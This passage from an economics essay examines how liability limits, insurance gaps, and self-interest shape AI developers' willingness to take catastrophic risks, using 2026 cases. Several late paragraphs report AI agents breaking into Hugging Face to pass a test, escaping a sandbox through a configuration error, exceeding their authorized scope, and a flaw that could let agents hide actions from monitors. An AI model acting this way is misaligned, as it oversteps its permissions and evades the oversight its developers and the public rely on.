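How much a founder would lose in a catastrophe depends greatly on what kind of catastrophe it is. If AI kills everyone, the founder dies too. If a company's model helps hackers shut down a country's power grid, the founder may lose only some shares, while other people suffer nearly all of the harm. (The worked examples again use invented figures.)

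### How the private share varies with the type of loss

An extinction would kill about eight billion people. A founder's share of that loss is tiny, one life and perhaps those of a partner and children, but it is everything the founder has. The founder described earlier, who has 40 years left and would give up two of them to build the first superhuman AI, would accept a 4.8 percent risk of extinction.

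If the catastrophe is instead an engineered pandemic that kills one person in ten, the founder's expected loss falls from 40 years to 4, and the threshold rises to 33 percent, although 800 million people would die. If the founder could halve their own risk by retreating somewhere remote, the threshold would reach 50 percent. Some founders have thought about retreating. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. Both thresholds leave out grief and lost money, so they are too high for most people.

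Many other disasters, such as a cyberattack on banks, would not physically endanger the founder. The private loss then depends on how much the company must pay and how much it has.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. In his example, someone with $30,000 in assets regards an accident that leaves them owing $100,000 the same as one that leaves them owing $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

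The next table shows the thresholds for AI companies that would each gain $10 billion if a step succeeded and be liable for all the harm if it went wrong.

| Possible harm | Company with $5 billion | Company with $100 billion | Company with $1 trillion | Company able to pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| $1 trillion | 66.7% | 9.1% | 1% | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 66.7% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.1% |

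If the step could do $1 trillion of harm, a company that had to pay in full would accept a risk of up to 1 percent. A company with $100 billion would accept up to 9.1 percent, and one with $5 billion would accept up to 66.7 percent. The smallest company's threshold is the same in every row because it would lose the same $5 billion whether an accident did $20 billion of harm or $10 trillion.

Shavell found that judgment-proof companies also take too few precautions. Suppose a $3 billion safety measure would cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster from 10 to 8 percent. The measure is well worth buying because it would prevent $20 billion of expected harm. But a company with only $100 billion to lose would not buy it, because it would save the company only about $2 billion in expected damages.

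That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts would expect the safety measure, the same company would now buy it, because doing so would eliminate the $10 billion in expected damages it would face otherwise. Shavell concluded that negligence rules can make companies careful even when they could not pay for all the harm.

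A negligence rule is much less useful for deciding whether to take the step at all. After buying the safety measure, the company could still impose an 8 percent risk of disaster on everyone else. Unless a court decided that taking the step was itself unreasonable, the company would owe them nothing, however rich it was, and liability would not add to its loss.

### What owners and staff can lose

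Under limited liability, shareholders do not have to pay the company's debts, so a founder with $20 billion in shares can lose no more than that as a shareholder. Victims can also sue founders and engineers for personal negligence, but companies usually agree to cover those costs. The founder's whole holding would pay for only 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster.

Companies can also arrange to have less to lose. They can put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets, or borrow against their property so that secured lenders collect before accident victims do.

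Scholars disagree about whether the leading AI companies are judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, that Anthropic and OpenAI might if investors gave them more money, and that many start-ups could not. Anthropic has since built up $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could now pay that amount. BP survived a larger loss, about $65 billion, from its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

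But Trout based the $20 billion figure on what insurers can cover, not on the most harm AI could do. Anthropic's cash and investments would pay for only 13 percent of a $1 trillion disaster.

Owners may still lose far more than victims can collect. Trout points out that the standard model counts current assets but not future profits. Before Anthropic's listing, observers expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a disaster destroyed the business, shareholders would lose all that value, even if victims received little more than the company's cash. For a step that would bring in $10 billion, the company's threshold would be about 1 percent based on its market value, compared with 7 percent based on its cash. An analyst estimating a company's willingness to take risks should therefore start with its market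 value, and use its assets to estimate how much victims would receive.

This estimate may exaggerate the loss, because bankruptcy does not always wipe out the owners. Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest utility, went bankrupt in 2019 over wildfires that its equipment had started. It emerged in 2020 with its old shareholders still owning part of it. Staff could lose even less, because they would keep their skills. California does not let employers stop people from joining a competitor, so an engineer whose company had failed could soon be building similar models elsewhere.

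Trout used to argue that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, but he now considers the race for market share and founders' overconfidence at least as important. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. This is a guess about two people, but it fits the earlier evidence that top leaders want more than money. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though his change of mind weakens the usual argument for making developers buy insurance. Judgment-proofness probably matters more among start-ups, which have less to lose and could become the developers most willing to proceed.

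### Why insurance may not fill the gap

Insurance can make a company that couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause behave as if it could, but only if the premium reflects the risk. Suppose a start-up with $5 billion could gain $2 billion from a step that might do $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, its threshold is 28.6 percent. If it had to buy full cover for a premium equal to the expected damage, its threshold would fall to 9.1 percent, the same as for a company that could pay the whole $20 billion. But if the insurer charged the same premium whether or not the start-up took the step, the start-up would lose nothing in a disaster and would proceed at almost any risk.

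The start-up would not choose to buy this insurance, because three-quarters of the premium would pay for damage that it could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell showed that a company that cares only about its average profit never buys cover for losses greater than its assets. A company that dislikes risk may buy it, but only if it has enough assets to protect. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell therefore considered requiring insurance for anyone taking part in a dangerous activity. He found that this too can reduce care if insurers cannot see how careful their customers are.

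A developer that wanted full insurance could not buy it. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of it. Standard policies also exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include several of the disasters that people most fear from AI.

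Anthropic told investors much the same in its prospectus. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes a further warning that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". Insurers' behavior supports these warnings.

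OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, and Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Paying claims this way is simpler than buying insurance, but victims can recover no more than the company already has.

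Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. New AI-specific policies may replace some of the lost coverage, as cyber insurance did after insurers removed computer attacks from ordinary policies. Some of these AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

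### Who would have to pay under current law

Even a wealthy developer bears none of the loss if its victims cannot win in court. Suppose a disaster does $1 trillion of harm, and the victims have a 30 percent chance of winning all of the developer's $100 billion. The developer's expected payment is then $30 billion, and its threshold for pursuing a $10 billion gain is 25 percent, compared with 9.1 percent if the victims were certain to win.

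In the United States, victims rely mostly on state law. To prove negligence, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this may be difficult because an AI agent that acts on its own can do harm in ways that are hard to predict, and a developer that followed accepted professional practice can argue that it took reasonable care. If a user got around the model's safeguards, the developer can also argue that the user caused the harm. The paper would allow this last defense only when the user was sophisticated, because otherwise developers could benefit from weak safeguards.

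A developer that warns the public about a harm can become easier to sue, because it can hardly call the harm unforeseeable after predicting it. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic cautions investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A developer that keeps quiet about the same risk may therefore expect to pay less.

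Proving causation is probably the greatest obstacle to holding a developer liable for the largest disasters. After a deliberately caused pandemic, victims might have to prove that one company's model made the difference, even though the attacker could have used textbooks or another model. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable under present law for many harms caused by several AI systems interacting, because nobody could say which system was responsible.

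Product liability can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful, but American courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

American courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near Los Angeles could not recover income they had lost when a huge gas leak drove away their customers, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A developer whose model disrupted the economy could likewise avoid paying for much of the loss.

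Customers may also have signed away some of their rights. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes how companies that sell AI legal advice limit their liability in their terms of service. Many of these companies are start-ups with little money. Their customers often chose AI because they could not afford a lawyer, so they can hardly afford to sue.

A California statute, described in the legislative digest *New Laws 2026*, bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. The developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

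California also considered giving developers a safe harbor. An early version of a bill, SB 813, offered legal protection, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", to developers whose systems had passed an approved private review. By May 2025, the bill would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

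The version that became law on September 9, 2026 contains no such protection. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which creates a voluntary system for approving independent AI auditors and gives the state until 2028 to set the criteria. In a lawsuit, an audit conducted under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit may help a developer persuade a jury that it was careful, but it provides no immunity. Failing to meet the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

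Congress has considered both stricter liability and more protection for developers:

- In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors used their AI, if the developers disclosed enough about how it worked.
- In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).
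- A House draft in June would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation that lasted a whole year would cost at most $365 million, less than 4 percent of a $10 billion gain.
- In September, senators were negotiating a bill that combined a duty of care with power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
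- On October 7, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, as reported by Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The European Union gives victims more help. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims do not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data, not purely financial losses. Member states can also exempt a company from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which might apply to a new kind of AI failure. The European Commission abandoned a separate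 proposal on AI liability in 2025.

EU regulators can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking the AI Act. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue pace. A fine of that size would matter to the company, but it isn't tied to how much harm a disaster would do.

### Outsiders who share the harm but little of the gain

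Any harm a developer does not pay for falls on other people, unless a government compensates them. A company with $100 billion would accept a 5 percent risk of doing $1 trillion of harm for a $10 billion gain, because it gains $4.5 billion on average while outsiders lose $45 billion. Proceeding could still be worthwhile for society if success brought other people more than about $43 billion in benefits, but the company has no financial reason to check whether the benefits would be that large.

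Victims in other countries may find it especially hard to recover their losses. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. A court in New York sent the victims' lawsuits to India, where Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, and its shareholders kept their business. People in a country with no AI company of its own could be in a similar position. They might gain from cheap medical advice or better software, but they would own few of the developer's shares and have little influence over it.

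Workers who lose their jobs to a new model may be worse off even if the step succeeds. If so, no level of risk is low enough to make the step worthwhile for them unless they are compensated. Anthropic acknowledges the wider problem in its prospectus, where it says that AI could concentrate wealth and power "both within and between countries" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

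Chakravorti objects that the prospectus counts these harms only as possible costs to shareholders. He and the charity Oxfam have listed 103 AI risks and who has been harmed by them, including Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing material. His examples mostly concern existing systems, some much simpler than frontier models, so they provide little evidence about catastrophes. They do show that AI can seriously harm people who are neither its customers nor its investors.

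### Whether developers are in the same boat

AI developers share the risk of extinction with everyone else, which is an important reason for them to be careful. A founder would die too, and a fortune would be no protection. But the common reassurance that shared risk will make developers careful is often false for harm short of extinction, because they may bear little of the loss. A founder might survive a pandemic in comfort, and a start-up's owners would lose $5 billion in a disaster that cost other people nearly $1 trillion.

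Even if a founder would lose no more from extinction than anyone else, the founder's threshold for proceeding can differ from the social threshold. Suppose every person would lose 100 from extinction, while success would bring a founder 20 and everyone else 1. The founder's threshold is 16.7 percent and the social threshold is about 1 percent. The two would match only if the founder also gained no more than anyone else from success. If a tenth of the population lost 2 from success because AI took their jobs, the social threshold would fall to about 0.7 percent, while the founder's would not change.

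Concern for others can close most of this gap. A founder who cared as much about 100 ordinary people as about themselves would have a threshold of about 1.2 percent. If they instead gave each of the world's eight billion people a millionth of the weight they gave themselves, their threshold would be almost exactly the social threshold of 1 percent. Even slight concern for strangers therefore makes the reassurance much stronger. But the students in Abatayo and colleagues' experiment showed little such restraint when their own earnings were at stake.

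Expecting a rival to proceed weakens the reassurance further. If the founder with no concern for others would gain nothing from a rival's success and thought the rival was 90 percent likely to take the same step, the founder's threshold would rise from 16.7 to 66.7 percent, even though the founder would die with everyone else if the step went wrong.

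## Telling unequal stakes from different risk estimates

When one developer takes a step that its peers have refused, critics tend to say it was greedy and supporters tend to say it judged the danger differently. The decision alone cannot settle the matter, because a low estimate of the risk and a high threshold lead to the same choice. Developer C, whose threshold is 20 percent, proceeds if it puts the risk at 10 percent. Developer A, whose threshold is 2 percent, would also proceed if it put the risk at 1 percent. (The figures for A, B and C are again invented.)

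### The same problem in auctions

Economists who study auctions face a similar difficulty, because a high bid can come from someone who wants the object more or from someone who overestimates its value. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, build a general model that covers both sales with private values, like the painting described earlier, and sales with a common value, like the drilling rights. Many sales combine the two. The buyer of a painting may love it, but may also hope to resell it and worry that it is a fake. A risky step in AI also combines them, since all the developers are estimating the same danger but each would make a different profit.

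*Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (Goeree and Offerman, 2000) models such a mixture. Each bidder has an estimate of the object's common value and a private cost of using it. The true common value is the average of all the estimates, so with two bidders, each estimate counts for half. Each bid therefore depends on half the bidder's estimate minus the bidder's cost. A bidder with an estimate of 100 and a cost of 20 bids the same as one with an estimate of 80 and a cost of 10, because both come to 30. The seller sees only the bid and cannot work out the estimate and cost behind it.

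They also find that the more uncertain the common value is, the less reliably the object goes to the bidder with the lowest cost. In the extreme case, the seller might as well choose the winner at random. If AI is similar, a developer that goes ahead alone while nobody knows much about the danger may just be the most optimistic one. As the evidence improves, that developer is more likely to be the one with the highest threshold, so better research on risk would make unequal stakes matter more.

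### What changes when developers pool their estimates

Suppose a step is worth −1 to the group. Each of five developers values it at −1 plus a deviation drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and proceeds if the total is above zero. The chance that at least one proceeds is 58 percent, as in the original unilateralist's curse. That chance is the same whether the deviations are errors, differences in stakes or a mixture. The results differ only after the developers share everything they know about the step.

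| What the deviations consist of | Chance that someone proceeds before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 58% | 1% |
| Half errors, half stakes (by variance) | 58% | 37% |
| Stakes only | 58% | 58% |

If the deviations are all errors, pooling replaces five estimates with their average, whose standard deviation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The average would have to be more than two standard deviations too high for the step to look worthwhile. If half the variance comes from stakes, pooling reduces the variance of the errors from 0.5 to 0.1 but doesn't change the variance from stakes, so at least one developer still proceeds more than a third of the time.

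An observer who initially thought "all errors" and "all stakes" equally likely would learn nothing from seeing someone proceed before pooling. If someone proceeded after pooling, the odds would be about 46 to 1 in favor of "all stakes". If only one developer proceeded after pooling, its stakes would have to differ from the others', because five developers with the same stakes and the same pooled estimate would all proceed or all refrain.

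Real developers don't share everything, and their errors are probably not independent, since they train similar models and read the same research. If half the variance of the errors were common to all five, pooling would leave a 10 percent chance of proceeding instead of 1 percent, even with equal stakes. So if all the developers proceed after sharing their estimates, they may still be making the same mistake.

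### Three tests

New evidence about the danger changes a developer's risk estimate, while a fine or a bonus changes its threshold for proceeding. An analyst can therefore try changing the estimate and the threshold separately.

**Does the decision change when others share their evidence?** If the developer was proceeding only because it underestimated the risk, it should stop once it sees what the others know. Their restraint alone should make it hesitate. Milgrom and Weber explain that in an ascending auction, bidders who are unsure of an object's value learn from watching others drop out, while a bidder with a purely private value has no reason to care when others do.

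This test works only if the shared estimate falls between the developers' thresholds. Without rivals, A, B and C would all refrain at a 25 percent risk and all proceed at 1 percent, even though their stakes are unequal. So a developer that stops after very alarming news has not shown that its stakes were equal to the others'.

One test is whether a developer's decision changes when only its payoff changes. Suppose C puts the risk at 17 percent, and a government announces a fine of 5 for proceeding. The fine lowers C's threshold from 20 to 15 percent, so C stops. A developer that cared only about the common good would ignore the fine, but so might a self-interested one whose risk estimate was far below its threshold. Payoffs also rarely change without affecting risk estimates, since a government that imposes a fine may know something about the danger.

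To test whether a developer would still favor a step if it did not stand to gain, an analyst can ask whether it would approve of the same step by an equally careful rival. The analyst can also ask people who know as much as the developer's staff but own no shares whether they favor the step. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could fill this role if their income does not depend on the developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators, so Accenture is not disinterested.

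The table gives the answers to expect from a developer that is close to its threshold.

| Why it proceeded | Others share their evidence | It faces a fine for proceeding | A rival would get the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It underestimated the risk | Stops | Carries on | Still favors the step |
| It had more to gain | Carries on | Stops | Loses interest or objects |
| Its interest lowered its estimate | Finds reasons to doubt the evidence | Stops, and may come to see more danger | Finds the step riskier than before |

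### How interest bends belief

The last row describes people who sincerely believe their estimates but would have reached different ones if they had stood to gain less. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) demonstrated this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Pairs of participants read the same documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Each participant guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then negotiated a settlement as the motorcyclist or the driver.

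When participants knew their roles before reading the papers, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent failed. The participants had identical evidence in both cases, so the larger gap must have come from how they read it. Sharing documents may therefore do less to help AI developers agree than the pooling example suggests. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the failure rate from 35 to 4 percent.

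Guy Mayraz (2011) found a similar bias in forecasts. In *Wishful Thinking*, participants looked at charts of past prices and predicted a later one. Some received more money if the price was high and others if it was low, and all earned more for accurate predictions. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones. The bias did not shrink when accuracy paid more, but it was smaller when the charts left less room for doubt.

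Fear can have the same effect as greed. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked people to identify patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock. People were worse at recognizing the patterns linked to a shock, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. The effect disappeared when only monetary gains were at stake, so the evidence that profit distorts judgment is less consistent than Mayraz's result implies. But developers have never observed human extinction and very much want it not to happen, so the shock result is a reason to doubt that they will estimate its risk accurately just because they would die too.

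These experiments involved small sums and short tasks, and nobody has measured the bias among AI executives, but its effect could still be large. Suppose an impartial reader of the evidence would estimate a risk at 25 percent, above C's threshold of 20 percent. If the hope of profit leads C to estimate 15 percent from the same evidence, C proceeds and can honestly say it disagrees with its critics about the danger. A survey would show a ten-point difference in risk estimates and no difference in motives, although C's stake caused the whole difference.

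Pooling cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. If all five developers in the earlier example overvalued the step by half a standard deviation, their chance of going ahead after pooling would be 13 percent instead of 1 percent. Such a bias is quite plausible because all frontier developers stand to gain from proceeding.

The influence of private stakes on risk estimates may be hardest to detect in developers' beliefs about their own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the risk depends heavily on its developers' choices. That is surely right, but it also means each company can have its own probability of disaster, p, based on how careful it thinks it is, and few people judge their own carefulness impartially. Lawfare recommends taking Amodei's policy views seriously while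 remembering that Anthropic's rising value may affect his analysis.

Executives may also say things they don't believe. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). Companies' actions in 2026 are therefore better evidence than their statements, although most of those actions fit more than one explanation.

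### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company then dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A model based on stakes alone predicts that a self-interested company would promise to pause only while it was well ahead, because a developer loses more by pausing, and prevents less of the danger, when a rival is close behind. But an altruistic company might write the same policy if it believed that its rivals were less careful, because pausing would give the lead to a more dangerous developer. Anthropic's policy change shows that its willingness to stop depends on its rivals. To find out why, one would have to know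 whether it would pause if a close competitor were just as careful.

### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find out how to pass the test. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, and in August it said it had halted some external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

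OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on September 20. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, less than two weeks after the incident.

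Neither company had less to gain than before, so if stakes alone had governed these decisions and nothing else had changed, neither would have stopped. The pauses count against the cynical view that developers ignore evidence of danger. But an incident can also persuade a company to stop for purely selfish reasons. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company 1 unit, a repeat of the incident would cost it 20, and the pause would prevent a repeat. If the company thinks a repeat is 2 percent likely, the pause saves it only 0.4 units on average. If the incident raises that estimate to 8 percent, the pause saves 1.6 on average, so pausing is worthwhile even if the company cares nothing for the victims.

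Fear of lawsuits and regulation would be another reason to avoid a repeat. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It would be useful to know whether people with nothing to gain from restarting would have restarted as soon. The Straits Times also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified this.

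OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If OpenAI had considered only its private stakes, it would have released the finished model unless it expected to lose by doing so. It may well have expected that, since businesses have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may also have lost little by holding the model back if a successor was close. In his reading of Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI acts on bad test results, but weak evidence of how much risk the company would accept for a model that customers wanted.

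### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

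Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, then companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and then governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The steps that would slow it down depended on others, and he wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

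A company with a lot to gain and close rivals has reason to propose a rule that stops everyone. In the earlier race between B and C, C would rather race than stop alone, but could still be better off under such a rule. An altruistic company that distrusted its rivals would propose much the same thing, so the proposal does not show whether a company is acting from self-interest or altruism.

Critics suggest less flattering explanations. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because new companies could not afford to meet the rules. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Freezing the race would keep the leading company ahead.

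However, it isn't clear that Anthropic had a technical lead to freeze, since by thezvi's account it was struggling against OpenAI that quarter. Other companies' and governments' reactions only partly fit the theory. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, only OpenAI and Anthropic were really competing at the frontier, so companies further behind should have objected, but Musk and Hassabis both expressed support. China, which is also behind, reacted as the theory predicts, and Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Expressing support doesn't commit a company to anything, though, while Altman at least promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

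Fear of regulation is a weaker explanation. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests Amodei wanted to pre-empt government rules as pressure for them grew. But he had been asking for rules since 2023, before that pressure. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, he was already calling for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His call for a slowdown came after the new evidence, which suggests that his estimate of the danger had risen.

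In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. This is a weak test of Amodei's sincerity, because postponing the sale of shares would not have made any model safer. But going ahead with the listing does show that he did not let his concern interfere with the company's financing.

### Zuckerberg's reply

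Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because users would not want misaligned agents and companies faced liability for harm, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

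A theory based on stakes alone predicts that a company that is behind will oppose an agreement to hold everyone in place, as Meta did. It also predicts that the company will hurry to catch up unless it can afford to wait. Meta can afford to wait more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI because it has advertising income, so the delay to Muse does not contradict the theory. Zuckerberg may also sincerely believe that the danger is smaller or that markets will control it. His argument about incentives is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but much less convincing for a disaster whose victims could never collect most of what they were owed.

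Zuckerberg and Amodei both favored restraints that would burden their own companies relatively little. Zuckerberg proposed that companies devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself. Meta had already made this commitment. It would be far harder for Anthropic because, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan. The limits Amodei favored on the pace of progress would be hardest on companies that need to catch up.

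*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares Zuckerberg's position to that of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them, so this is the advice one would expect from someone with Huang's stakes. He may be sincere, but others can learn little about the danger from his advice.

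### The delay in November

The best evidence against an explanation based on stakes alone is Anthropic's decision to delay its next model. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was transferring more than 100 others.

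A company that cared only about its position should not have delayed while its rivals carried on. thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, so the delay also went further than he expected.

It may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic could use many of the same chips to serve customers. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that earlier that month the company had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A reputation for caution also brings benefits. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

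Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this may not mean that investors thought the delay would cost little. The same essay also said that Claude had sped up the company's work on its own software, and Mynavi News reports that this drew attention and sent shares in companies such as Salesforce and Adobe down. Investors may also have known about the delay already, because Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, probably the same one. If it was the same delay, Anthropic chose it before it had the money from its listing, so the new cash cannot explain the choice.

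The timing again raised the question of regulation, because Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei's proposals would let the authorities block the training of dangerous models, keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and leave states free to pass stricter laws in many areas. A company that mainly feared regulation would hardly ask for so much, though it might hope for rules that it already followed and its rivals did not.

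Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of that time. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition affects Anthropic's choices. However, Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first step, and an altruist might also fear letting less careful rivals get ahead.

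January will be a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone training again if its safety work is not good enough by then. Suppose a rival releases a much stronger model before then and the safety work is still behind. If Anthropic starts training anyway, its competitive position will be the most likely reason. If it waits, it will have given up more than it did in November, when, according to thezvi, it had the best model on the market.

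## Choosing measures that lower the highest threshold

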